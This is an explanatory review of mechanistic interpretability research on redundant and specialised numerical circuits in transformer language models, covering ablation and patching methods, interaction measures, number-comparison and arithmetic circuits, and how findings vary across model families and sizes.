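# Redundant and specialised numerical circuits in transformer language models, and how they vary with scale

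## Circuits, ablation, and what redundancy and specialisation mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Some continuations depend on numbers. For example, a good prediction after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" is a two-digit number above 32, and a good prediction after "27 + 15 =" is 42. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have traced several such behaviours to circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts and connections that reproduce its behaviour on a task.

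Parts of a circuit are redundant when they can replace one another, so that removing them together does more damage than the total from removing each one separately. A part is specialised when it matters for one task, or one piece of a task, and not for others. Someone who switches off a redundant part and sees no change may conclude that it does nothing, when another part has made up for the loss. Redundancy and specialisation may also change with scale, meaning the number of parameters (the numbers that training sets). There is little direct evidence on this, because few studies have compared an arithmetic circuit across models of many sizes.

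### How components add up to an answer

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short runs of digits. Model families split numbers differently. GPT-2 produces the two-digit ending of a year as one token, but Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 do not. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) therefore left Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 out of its comparison of models on the year task.

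A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At each token's position, it keeps a running total of that vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Layers don't overwrite what is already in the stream, but a later component can cancel an earlier one's output by adding its negative.

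Layers are of two kinds, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from some earlier positions into the current one. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. To compute 27 + 15, heads have to bring the two operands to the position where the answer will appear, since no other part moves information between positions. A "component" is the unit a study intervenes on, which can be a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

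After the last layer the model rescales the stream and converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. That score is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Since the stream is a sum, the logit difference is a sum as well, as long as the rescaling factor stays fixed:

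$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})\cdot\Big(e + \sum_i c_i\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the token vector, $c_i$ is the output of component $i$, $\sigma$ is the rescaling factor, and the two $w$ vectors are the directions in the stream that raise the two answers' logits. The term for component $i$ is its direct contribution to the answer, which excludes any effect it has through later components.

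This additivity is the main reason to measure in logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A flaw of the logit difference is that it also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit. The year task has many right answers, so studies have to average or sum over them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues subtracted the mean logit of the invalid endings from the mean logit of the valid ones.

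### Removing a component, or replacing it

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and seeing what changes. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's average output as a fixed offset. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zero ablation in GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the set, which is why *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats it as the conservative option. The choice of reference set therefore matters. If every prompt in it asks for a sum, the average retains the information that a sum is wanted.

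Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. In the year task, that prompt usually has 01 as the last two digits of the start year, which pushes the model towards early end years. A single substitute can be unrepresentative, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 substitutes for each ablation and still saw a lot of variation between them.

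Resampling is one direction of a more general technique, activation patching, in which an experimenter copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Copying from a corrupted prompt into a good run tests whether the component is necessary. Copying from the good prompt into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits. If the answer needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks a good run, but restoring A alone does not bring the answer back, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A does no harm, because B is intact, while restoring A alone brings the answer back. A search that only corrupts good runs, one component at a time, will therefore miss a redundant pair.

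The two directions can give very different results in real models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by each method on the year task. The rank correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and only 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. It was close to 1 on a grammar task in which the good and corrupted prompts differ by one word, so some of the disagreement comes from how much the prompts differ. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared patching with zero ablation of the same components in another 1.5-billion-parameter model and found sizeable gaps, between 0.22 and 0.85, in all five cases tested.

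The effect of ablating a component can also differ from its direct contribution. Ablation removes the component's own term from the sum and changes every later component that took its output as input. McGrath and colleagues found that this total effect was smaller than the direct contribution for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts, although one would expect it to be at least as large. Later layers had changed in ways that offset part of the damage, which is called self-repair.

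### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers test a proposed circuit $C$ by ablating everything outside it. The circuit is faithful if the average logit difference that remains, $F(C)$, is close to the full model's, $F(M)$. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for retrieving the right one of two names had an average logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% for each of four tasks, including the year task.

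A faithfulness score depends as much on the method as on the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices an experimenter has to make, including the replacement value, the token positions and the direction of patching. It reviews seven published studies and finds no two with the same combination. Changing one choice often changed the score considerably, so comparing a score of 85% from one paper with 92% from another may mean very little.

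Faithfulness also has a blind spot where redundancy is concerned. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical chains of components, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit containing only one chain is perfectly faithful and leaves out half the mechanism. Their remedy is completeness: for any set $K$ of circuit components, the circuit without $K$ should perform like the model without $K$, so the gap

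$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the imaginary model, let $K$ be the chain that the circuit contains. The circuit is now empty and the model still answers, so the gap is as large as it can be. Their real circuit passed when they chose $K$ at random or by type of head, but a targeted search turned up sets with a gap of 3.09, nearly the whole logit difference. Trying every $K$ is out of the question, since the number of sets doubles with each added component. Tigges and colleagues observe that people seldom run the test at all, which means that a published circuit usually comes with a faithfulness score and no completeness score.

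### The interaction between two components

For two components the question has a compact form. Let $d(a)$ be the drop in logit difference after ablating $a$, $d(b)$ the drop after ablating $b$, and $d(ab)$ the drop after ablating both. The interaction is

$$I = d(ab) - d(a) - d(b).$$

Take a score of 1 that falls to 0 when the mechanism fails, and three toy pairs:

| Toy pair | d(a) | d(b) | d(ab) | I |
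|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| The parts add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both parts are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive interaction indicates redundancy. The formula is equivalent to $I = [d(ab) - d(b)] - d(a)$, where the bracketed term is the effect of removing $a$ when $b$ is already gone. $I$ is therefore how much more important $a$ becomes once $b$ is missing. The formula is symmetric, so the same holds with $a$ and $b$ swapped.

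The year task in GPT-2 small gives real examples of both positive and negative interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues numbered the MLP layers from zero and mean-ablated the early ones in pairs. Ablating MLP 1 alone reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107. The interaction is therefore $I$ = +0.216, and each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. For MLP 0 and MLP 2, the interaction was −0.391. A chain produces a negative interaction. If MLP 2 depends on MLP 0's output, removing MLP 0 already disables part of MLP 2, so removing MLP 2 as well reduces performance by less than it otherwise would.

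Some papers use "redundancy" for the opposite sign of interaction, so readers have to check the convention. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses the word for a joint effect below the sum. So does *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), where 94% of the three-way ablation results fell below the sum. By the definition used here, those are negative interactions. They suggest that the parts depend on one another, or that the first removal had already pushed the score near its floor. The direction of patching also reverses the sign. If an experimenter restores components instead of removing them, a pair in which either part suffices gives a gain of 1 for each part alone and 1 for both together, so the joint effect is below the sum.

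### Five situations that share a name

Even with the sign settled, people use "redundancy" for situations with different mechanisms. Parallel contributors are components that do similar work but contribute independently of each other, so their interaction is zero however alike they look. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three heads in the name-retrieval circuit, all labelled "backup", had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present.

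Parallel contributors easily look redundant when ablation effects are measured by accuracy. If the model with the additive toy pair answers correctly whenever its score is above 0.2, removing either part leaves a score of 0.5 and a right answer, while removing both gives a wrong answer. The drops in accuracy are 0, 0 and 1, so $I$ is +1 even though nothing in the network has compensated for a removed part.

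A dormant backup, by contrast, has little effect in the intact model and a larger effect once another component is removed. This is redundancy in the strict sense, and it is hard to detect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect (zero) in the intact model, so no score built from those quantities can tell them apart. In GPT-2 small's name-retrieval circuit, removing the main heads and their known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing them individually.

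Damage can also shrink because an opposing component weakens. Some heads oppose the answer that earlier heads favour, and they oppose it less when those earlier heads are ablated. Suppose $a$ contributes +1.0 and an opponent $n$ contributes −0.4, which weakens to −0.1 when $a$ is missing. Then $d(a)$ = 0.7, $d(n)$ = −0.4 and $d(an)$ = 0.6, so $I$ = +0.3. If the opponent is replaced by a backup that contributes nothing at first and +0.3 once $a$ is missing, $d(a)$ is still 0.7 and $I$ is still +0.3. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires measuring the components' direct contributions. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did this for name retrieval in GPT-2 XL. After they ablated ten retrieval heads, the rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits. About 0.32 of that came from weakened opponents and 0.51 from a net rise in the other components'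 contributions, with the remainder due to the final rescaling.

Two components may also carry the same information to the same place by different routes, but whether that makes them redundant depends on what later components use. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) splits each interaction into a redundant and a synergistic part. It reports a redundant part of 0.226 and a synergistic part of zero for two groups of heads in the name-retrieval circuit that both signal a repeated name, so one group can probably replace the other. Finding the same information in two places is weaker evidence of redundancy. A classifier trained on a model's activations might recover an operand from ten components when later layers use only one, and ablating the other nine would change nothing.

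Those nine would be irrelevant to the task, with drops of 0 separately and 0 jointly. People often mistake this case for redundancy. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review early experiments on BERT, an older language model with 144 heads. Most heads contributed little when removed one at a time, and the review describes the overall finding as "massive redundancy". Single removals alone do not support that description, because irrelevant heads would give the same result. Kadem and Zheng also note that two heads with the same function look unimportant when removed separately but important when removed together.

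### Specialisation

A head is specialised if it matters for some tasks but not others, so measuring specialisation takes at least two tasks or subtasks. If removing a head ruins addition, the head is important for addition, but it is specialised only if removing it doesn't impair other tasks, such as subtraction or retrieving a name.

Under the definitions above, specialisation and redundancy need not conflict, although Kadem and Zheng see a "fundamental tension" between them. Specialisation compares one component's effects across tasks, while redundancy compares components within a task. For example, two heads might both carry the tens digit of an operand, with either one sufficient, and matter for nothing else. The pair would have an interaction of +1 on tens digits, and removing it would have no effect on any other task, so it would be both fully redundant and fully specialised.

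This specialisation would also be easy to overlook, because ablating either head alone has no effect on any task, including tens digits. The head appears to have no speciality until its partner is removed. A survey that removes components one at a time will therefore tend to undercount specialists wherever a circuit is redundant.

The range of prompts also matters. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, but they think redundancy is more likely to appear when a study covers only a small part of what the model was trained on. Two heads might do different jobs on ordinary text but the same job when the model adds two-digit numbers. They would then be redundant on an addition benchmark but specialised in general, and a wider set of prompts could make the redundancy disappear.

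### What could change with scale

"Larger models have more redundant circuits" could be a claim about any of three quantities. The first is the number of components in the circuit. The second is the fraction of the model they make up, which can fall while the number rises. For example, 20 heads out of 144 is 14%, while 40 out of 1,200 is about 3%. The fraction also depends on the unit. The name-retrieval circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, but Wang and colleagues count a head separately at each token position, which gives 1.1%. The third is redundancy itself, which neither of the other two measures, because a large circuit might consist entirely of parts whose effects add, or of parts that are all needed.

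The remaining quantity is the share of damage repaired. Gupta and colleagues write $D$ for the direct contribution that an intervention removes and $H$ for the resulting fall in logit difference, so the share is $(D - H)/D$. In one experiment, they stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410M at very low precision. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by 0.54, so the rest of the network repaired about 68% of the damage.

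Comparing this share across models requires damage of similar size, but removing the top ten heads does different amounts of damage in different models. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared their models at the same $D$. The share still includes the effects of weakened opposing components and rescaling as well as backups, so a change in it with model size does not necessarily mean that redundancy has changed.

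## How models decide which of two numbers is larger

Studies of number comparison use two kinds of prompt. In the year task, the prompt contains one year and the model has to continue with any later year. In the other kind, the prompt contains both numbers, and the model either answers "Yes" or "No" or repeats the larger number. The studies rarely use both the same prompt and the same model, so a difference between two results could come from either.

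### The year task in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, introduced the year task and traced its circuit in GPT-2 small. Their main score is the total probability the model gives to endings above the start year, minus the total for the other endings. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered 99 would score 100%, so they also measured how sharply the probability rises at the start year. For this they subtracted the probability of the year just before the start year from that of the year just after it, and GPT-2 small scored 6.0%.

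They found the circuit with path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another along a chosen route and leaves its other routes unchanged. They took the replacement from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. Working backwards from the logits, they found that the last four MLP layers (8 to 11) and head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1) had the largest direct effects. Further patching identified the heads in layers 5 to 9 that bring the start year to these MLPs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the circuit as eight heads and four MLP layers, in two functional groups.

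Attention heads carry the start year, and the MLP layers compare other years with it. Hanna and colleagues showed this by multiplying each component's output by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, to find which years' logits it raises. With a start year of 1732, the heads raise the logit for 32. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits for years above 32, and MLP 11 raises those for roughly the first 50 years after 32. MLP 8 works mostly through the later MLPs. Patching its indirect routes lowered performance by 39%, while patching its direct route lowered it by 14%.

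When the circuit received the real start year and everything else received 01, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When the circuit received 01 and everything else received the real start year, the score was −36.6%, so the rest of the model can't do the task while the circuit carries the wrong year. This doesn't quite rule out backups elsewhere in the model, because the circuit was still pushing the answer towards years after 01, which could have outweighed a weaker correct signal.

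The comparison is also spread over many neurons. Each neuron only scales a fixed vector, so its effects on the different years always keep the same proportions. Greater-than needs a different pattern for each start year, so no single neuron can compute it. In MLP 10, most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no effect when patched individually, and the ten most important ones together roughly computed greater-than. These neurons seem to contribute in parallel, but summing their direct contributions can't show whether one would contribute more if another were removed. The pairwise ablations by Vaidvanathan and colleagues described above covered early MLP layers, not these four.

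The circuit is specialised for one way of continuing text more than for comparing numbers in general. On its own it recovered 98.8% of performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY is any two digits, and 88.9% on a price range. It recovered only 67.8% on a rising list of years, because there the model also used MLP 7 and two more heads. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it produces wrong answers, still favouring later years after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". After "1732 is smaller than 17", the model repeats 32, using a different set of heads and MLPs.

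Whole heads may be too coarse a unit for this circuit. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the weight matrices of every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small into independent directions and trained a mask to keep as few as possible. On the year task, they could drop about 95% of the directions with a fairly small change in the output probabilities (a KL divergence of 0.23). The exact-match score was only 0.33, compared with 0.77 for name retrieval, but this may exaggerate what the model lost, because many valid years have similar probabilities and the top one can change easily. If the decomposition is right, two heads could overlap along one direction and do separate jobs along others, and ablating whole heads would not distinguish the overlap from the separate jobs.

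### One question put to six models

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked whether larger models share a comparison circuit. They studied four Qwen models, one Llama 3 and one Gemma 2, ranging from 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts had the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and every model got at least 98% of 1,000 random examples right.

Each test pair consisted of a prompt whose answer is "Yes" and the same prompt with the numbers swapped. The experimenters patched in the restoring direction, copying activations from the "Yes" run into the "No" run, and measured how far the logits moved, where 0 means no change and 1 means a full match with the "Yes" run. In every model, patching the residual stream at the start of either number made a difference. This is expected because two random four-digit numbers have different first digits about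 eight times in nine. The benchmark therefore mostly tests comparison of first digits and has few pairs like 1923 and 1987, where the answer depends on a later digit.

When attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B were patched one at a time at the last position, heads 24.5 and 24.7 scored highest, at 0.371 and 0.204. The next head scored 0.073. The same two heads scored highest for both two-digit and eight-digit numbers, with higher scores for the longer numbers. Head 24.5 scored 0.272 for two-digit numbers and 0.465 for eight-digit numbers.

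Bhardia and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Along the top two directions, each head's outputs formed separate clusters for "Yes" and "No" prompts. This separation was absent from the stream entering layer 24 but present in the stream entering layer 25. They also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of a head's top direction to its output while the model runs. The gap between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No" shifted roughly in proportion to that multiple and often changed sign. They conclude that the two heads create the greater-than signal rather than amplify an existing one.

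The steering result is good evidence that these directions affect the answer, but the claim about where the signal originates is less well supported. A plot of the two directions with the most variation can miss a separation along a third direction. Attention heads also read from earlier positions, so the comparison could have happened at the second number, with the heads only copying the result to the end of the prompt.

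There is some reason to think this happens. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts ending "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", with various two-digit numbers. They found that head 14.14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where the stream then contains

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2).$$

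Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a distance along its direction. Neurons in MLP 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges of values, and neurons in MLP 15 combine these comparisons into one that covers the whole range. By the end of layer 15, a single direction at the second number's position holds the result.

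There, the model stores which of the two positions has the larger number. When Hindupur and colleagues copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, which was in the same position as 60. They ranked all 37,888 neurons in the two MLP layers and found 12, six in each layer, that mattered whichever number they changed. Holding those 12 at their old values during a patch removed much of the patch's effect. They don't claim that the model needs these parts, because other routes might take over if they were missing.

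In the six-model study, the top head in Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 18 and acts at the last position. It could just be copying the result of a comparison that MLPs 14 and 15 have already computed. This is a guess, because the two studies used different prompts. Patching both sites on the same prompts would test it.

### Separate branches for "Yes" and "No"

Bhardia and colleagues also traced the inputs to the two heads in Qwen2.5-3B and the neurons that depend on them. Head 20.12 had the largest effect on both heads, at 0.149 through 24.5 and 0.105 through 24.7. They scored neurons by their direct contribution to "Yes" over "No". The strongest "Yes" neuron, in layer 30, depended most on 24.5, and the strongest "No" neuron, in layer 31, depended most on 24.7. They interpret this as a circuit that splits at 20.12 into a "Yes" branch and a "No" branch. If so, the two heads are specialised for different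 answers rather than redundant.

Two neurons are limited evidence for that conclusion. In Qwen3-1.7B, head 15.9 likewise feeds the two top heads, 17.1 and 17.11, but the rest of the pattern is less clear. The strongest "Yes" neuron depended most on 17.11, while the strongest "No" neuron depended most on 17.9, which isn't among the ten heads with the highest patching scores. Bhardia and colleagues describe the branching as consistent across all four Qwen models, but they give neuron scores for only these two models. A more direct test would be to ablate 24.5 and 24.7 separately and together, on "Yes" prompts and on "No" prompts. If the branches are separate, ablating each one should damage mainly one answer.

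### Are the Qwen models more localised?

The main conclusion of the six-model study is that the Qwen models use a localised circuit, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads. The table below shows the patching scores of the two highest-scoring heads in each model. The last column shows their combined share of the top ten heads' total score.

| Model | Best head | Second head | Best ÷ second | Share of top ten |
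|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1: 0.317 | 17.11: 0.277 | 1.1 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5: 0.371 | 24.7: 0.204 | 1.8 | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5: 0.332 | 23.0: 0.168 | 2.0 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15: 0.217 | 20.1: 0.126 | 1.7 | 33% |
| Llama3-8B | 15.4: 0.232 | 13.21: 0.090 | 2.6 | 47% |
| Gemma2-9B | 25.8: 0.083 | 38.14: 0.070 | 1.2 | 30% |

(The prose of the study calls the best head in Qwen2.5-7B 18.5, but its table of scores and its figure captions have 18.15.)

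These numbers don't group by model family. The gap between the best and second-best heads is larger in Llama than in any Qwen model, and Llama's top two heads have a larger share than those of Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-1.7B. Only Gemma looks clearly different, because its best head scores just 0.083.

Bhardia and colleagues also argue that in Llama and Gemma, the "Yes" and "No" prompts already separate in the residual stream before the best head's layer. In Llama, the separation appears in layer 12, while the best head, 15.4, is in layer 15. This suggests that 15.4 passes on an existing signal, but a signal that appears within one layer could also be local, just in a different place from the one head patching found. In Gemma, the separation builds up gradually from about layer 18, which fits the "distributed" description better.

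The study also provides little evidence about the effect of scale. All the Qwen models are smaller than the Llama and Gemma models, so a difference between the groups could come from family or from size. Within Qwen, the top two heads' share shows no consistent trend with size. It rises from 39% to 48% between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but falls from 66% to 33% between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Model family does seem to matter on other tasks. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on name retrieval, repeated sequences and factual recall, none of which involves numbers. Ablating one head did 80% damage to name retrieval in every Qwen2.5 model, while the Pythia models took two to five ablations. On repeated sequences, Qwen2.5-7B took 6 ablations, Pythia-1.4B took 22 and Pythia-6.9B took 28.

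Venkatesh attributes the gap between the two families to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share the keys and values computed from earlier positions. Part of the gap may come from how much is disabled at a time, since disabling one shared set of keys and values affects every head that uses it. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe. Attention type can't explain the split that Bhardia and colleagues report, because Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also use grouped-query attention.

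Even if Gemma's computation is distributed, it is not necessarily redundant. The low scores count slightly against redundancy, because two active heads that can replace each other should both score high when restored, and no head in Gemma does.

The ten highest scores for single heads in Gemma add up to 0.51. The two prompts in a pair end with the same words, so restoring every head at the last position reproduces the "Yes" run exactly and scores 1. The remaining 0.49 must come from other heads with small effects or from heads that work only in combination. Such dependence between heads is closer to the opposite of redundancy. Dormant backup heads could also exist, but this method wouldn't find them.

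Qwen3-1.7B has the reverse pattern, with ten scores that add up to 1.53. Either some of the gains overlap or heads further down the list have negative scores. Overlap wouldn't prove redundancy here either. Head 15.9 feeds 17.1, so restoring either one restores part of the same signal, as in any chain. The study patched heads only one at a time, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

### Heads that attend to the right number

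Researchers often look for circuit heads by picking those with a suitable attention pattern. For the year task, these are heads that attend from the last position to the start year. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how well this works in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any one token.

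Xu ran 500 year-task prompts and counted an answer as correct if the most likely next token was a two-digit number above the start year. All three models scored 99.6%. Xu then mean-ablated together the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the start year. Accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia, 0.6 in OLMo and 4.6 in OLMoE. As a control, Xu ablated ten random sets of five heads from the same layers, which had practically no effect in any model.

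The selected heads are therefore important in Pythia, but in OLMo and OLMoE a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to how much accuracy depends on it. In OLMoE, ablating eight heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, more than ablating the five heads chosen for this task. Ablating heads of that type did not lower accuracy in Pythia and lowered it by only 0.2 points in OLMo.

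Ablating the five OLMo heads lowered the logit difference between valid and invalid years by 1.98, from about 5.0, but the top answer almost always stayed valid. Xu takes this as a sign of a distributed, redundant design. A simpler reading is that the five heads supply about 40% of the difference, and other components supply enough to keep the answer valid without compensating for the lost heads. Showing redundancy would require ablating these heads together with another group.

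The accuracy measure also has a problem. The start years in Xu's prompts end in 88 or lower, so an answer of 99 is always correct. A model that had lost all information about the start year could still score close to 100% by defaulting to late years. The logit difference has a milder version of this problem, because a general preference for late years would raise it. Hanna and colleagues' measure of how sharply the probability rises at the start year would help, because it is near zero for a model that ignores the start year.

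In Xu's study, three models with about the same number of active parameters lost between 0.6 and 68.6 points on the same task with the same procedure, although OLMo and OLMoE share training data and much of their design. Each model is a single training run, so some of this variation could be due to chance. Researchers who compare one model at each size, each from a different family, could easily mistake such variation for an effect of size. Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the sizes of greater-than circuits within the Pythia family.

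### The claim that any eight even-numbered heads suffice

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) makes a much stronger redundancy claim. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answers "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" when the word "Answer:" follows the question, but outputs 9.11 when the prompt has a "Q:" and "A:" layout. Copying layer 10's attention output from the correct run into the faulty run fixed the answer. Sandoval then copied subsets of the layer's 32 heads and reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough. Seven or fewer never worked, and neither did any set of odd-numbered heads.

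Very few prompts support the claim that the 16 heads are interchangeable and any eight could be missing, which would be remarkable redundancy if true. Sandoval ran each subset 50 times and the full repair 1,000 times, but the model always chose its most likely token, so repeated runs of one prompt should give identical output. The 1,000 successes are therefore close to a single observation, and the reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% doesn't measure how well the repair would work on other numbers.

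Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers. The model already compared three of them correctly in both layouts, so they needed no repair. It got 10.9 and 10.11 wrong, and the repair failed every time. Sandoval counts this as success on four pairs out of five, but only two pairs needed the repair, and it worked on one of them.

It is also unclear how many subsets Sandoval tested. Sandoval reports testing every combination but gives a total of more than 3,000 trials. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from 16, so 50 runs of each would come to 643,500. The account of the prompts is also inconsistent, since an appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" layout as the one that works.

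The even-odd split is hard to believe. The numbering of heads within a layer is mostly arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, provided that heads which share keys and values stay together. There is therefore no obvious reason why training would put comparison in the even positions, and an indexing error in the code seems at least as likely. An easy check would be to swap even and odd heads within each sharing group, along with their weights, and repeat the experiment. The effect comes from the code if the repair still works with whichever heads now have even numbers, but it is a property of the model if the repair follows the original heads to their new positions.

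Even a genuine threshold at eight heads might not be evidence of redundancy. Because answers are scored only as right or wrong, heads whose effects simply add could produthe same threshold if adding the eighth makes their combined effect large enough to change the answer to 9.8. Measuring the logit difference as the number of copied heads goes from 1 to 16 would distinguish a steady rise from a jump. A proper test would also use a few hundred number pairs that the model gets wrong and include sets that mix even and odd heads. Testing whether the even heads are specialised for comparison would require removing them from runs in which the model is right, both on number prompts and on prompts without numbers.

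## Attention heads that carry the operands

To complete "27 + 15 =", a model uses attention heads to bring both operands to the last position. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced this transfer mainly in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They patched single attention and MLP layers between questions that differed only in their operands. At the last position, the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects.

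They then used pairs with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a layer's output between the two sums should still have an effect if the layer carries the operands, but not if it carries the result. The effect of the MLPs around layer 20 fell sharply, while the attention layers with the largest effects stayed much the same. This suggests that attention brings in the operands and the later MLPs compute the sum. They report the same overall pattern in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic.

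### How little transfer is enough

Patching whole layers shows where transfer happens, but not how much of it the model needs. To measure that, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, blocked more and more of the transfer until performance fell. Their main task was A + B + C in Llama-3-8B, with operands from 0 to 100, each a single token. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Their faithfulness score is the share of the full model's correctly answered prompts that the restricted model also answers correctly.

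They first stopped operand values from moving between positions in the early layers. At each position, they replaced the state after a given layer with its average over prompts that had the same token there but different operands before it. The state at "15" then still represents a 15 in a sum, but contains no information about the other numbers. Faithfulness stayed high when they did this for layers 0 to 14 and collapsed when they included layer 15.

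Next, they restricted attention from layer 15 onwards so that only the last position could read from the others, though every position could still read a start-of-text token. This did no further damage, so the model doesn't need to work out A + B at B's position and then pass on the subtotal. Number comparison seems to work differently, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where Hindupur and colleagues found a head that copies the first number to the second number's position.

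Finally, Mamidanna and colleagues limited the layers in which the last position could read from other positions. Layers 15 and 16 were enough for a faithfulness of 99.5%. The same restrictions worked about as well for three operands in Llama-3.1-8B. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J can hardly do three-operand problems, so they tested these models on two operands. The table gives faithfulness in per cent, with the full model's accuracy in brackets.

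| Task | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.5 (99.4) | 99.5 (99.8) | – | – |
| A + B − C | 94.4 (93.2) | 97.4 (95.6) | – | – |
| A − B + C | 31.2 (29.6) | 96.7 (97.7) | – | – |
| A − B − C | 99.5 (74.8) | 98.3 (95.6) | – | – |
| A + B | 85.4 (96.2) | 77.1 (95.3) | 62.0 (58.4) | 64.7 (55.9) |
| A − B | 98.7 (89.9) | 88.9 (51.8) | 55.1 (22.6) | 50.6 (35.7) |
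| A × B | 71.0 (93.7) | 50.3 (73.7) | 78.0 (13.1) | 79.4 (31.6) |
| A ÷ B | 88.7 (96.6) | 77.9 (81.4) | 49.0 (22.0) | 44.0 (31.3) |

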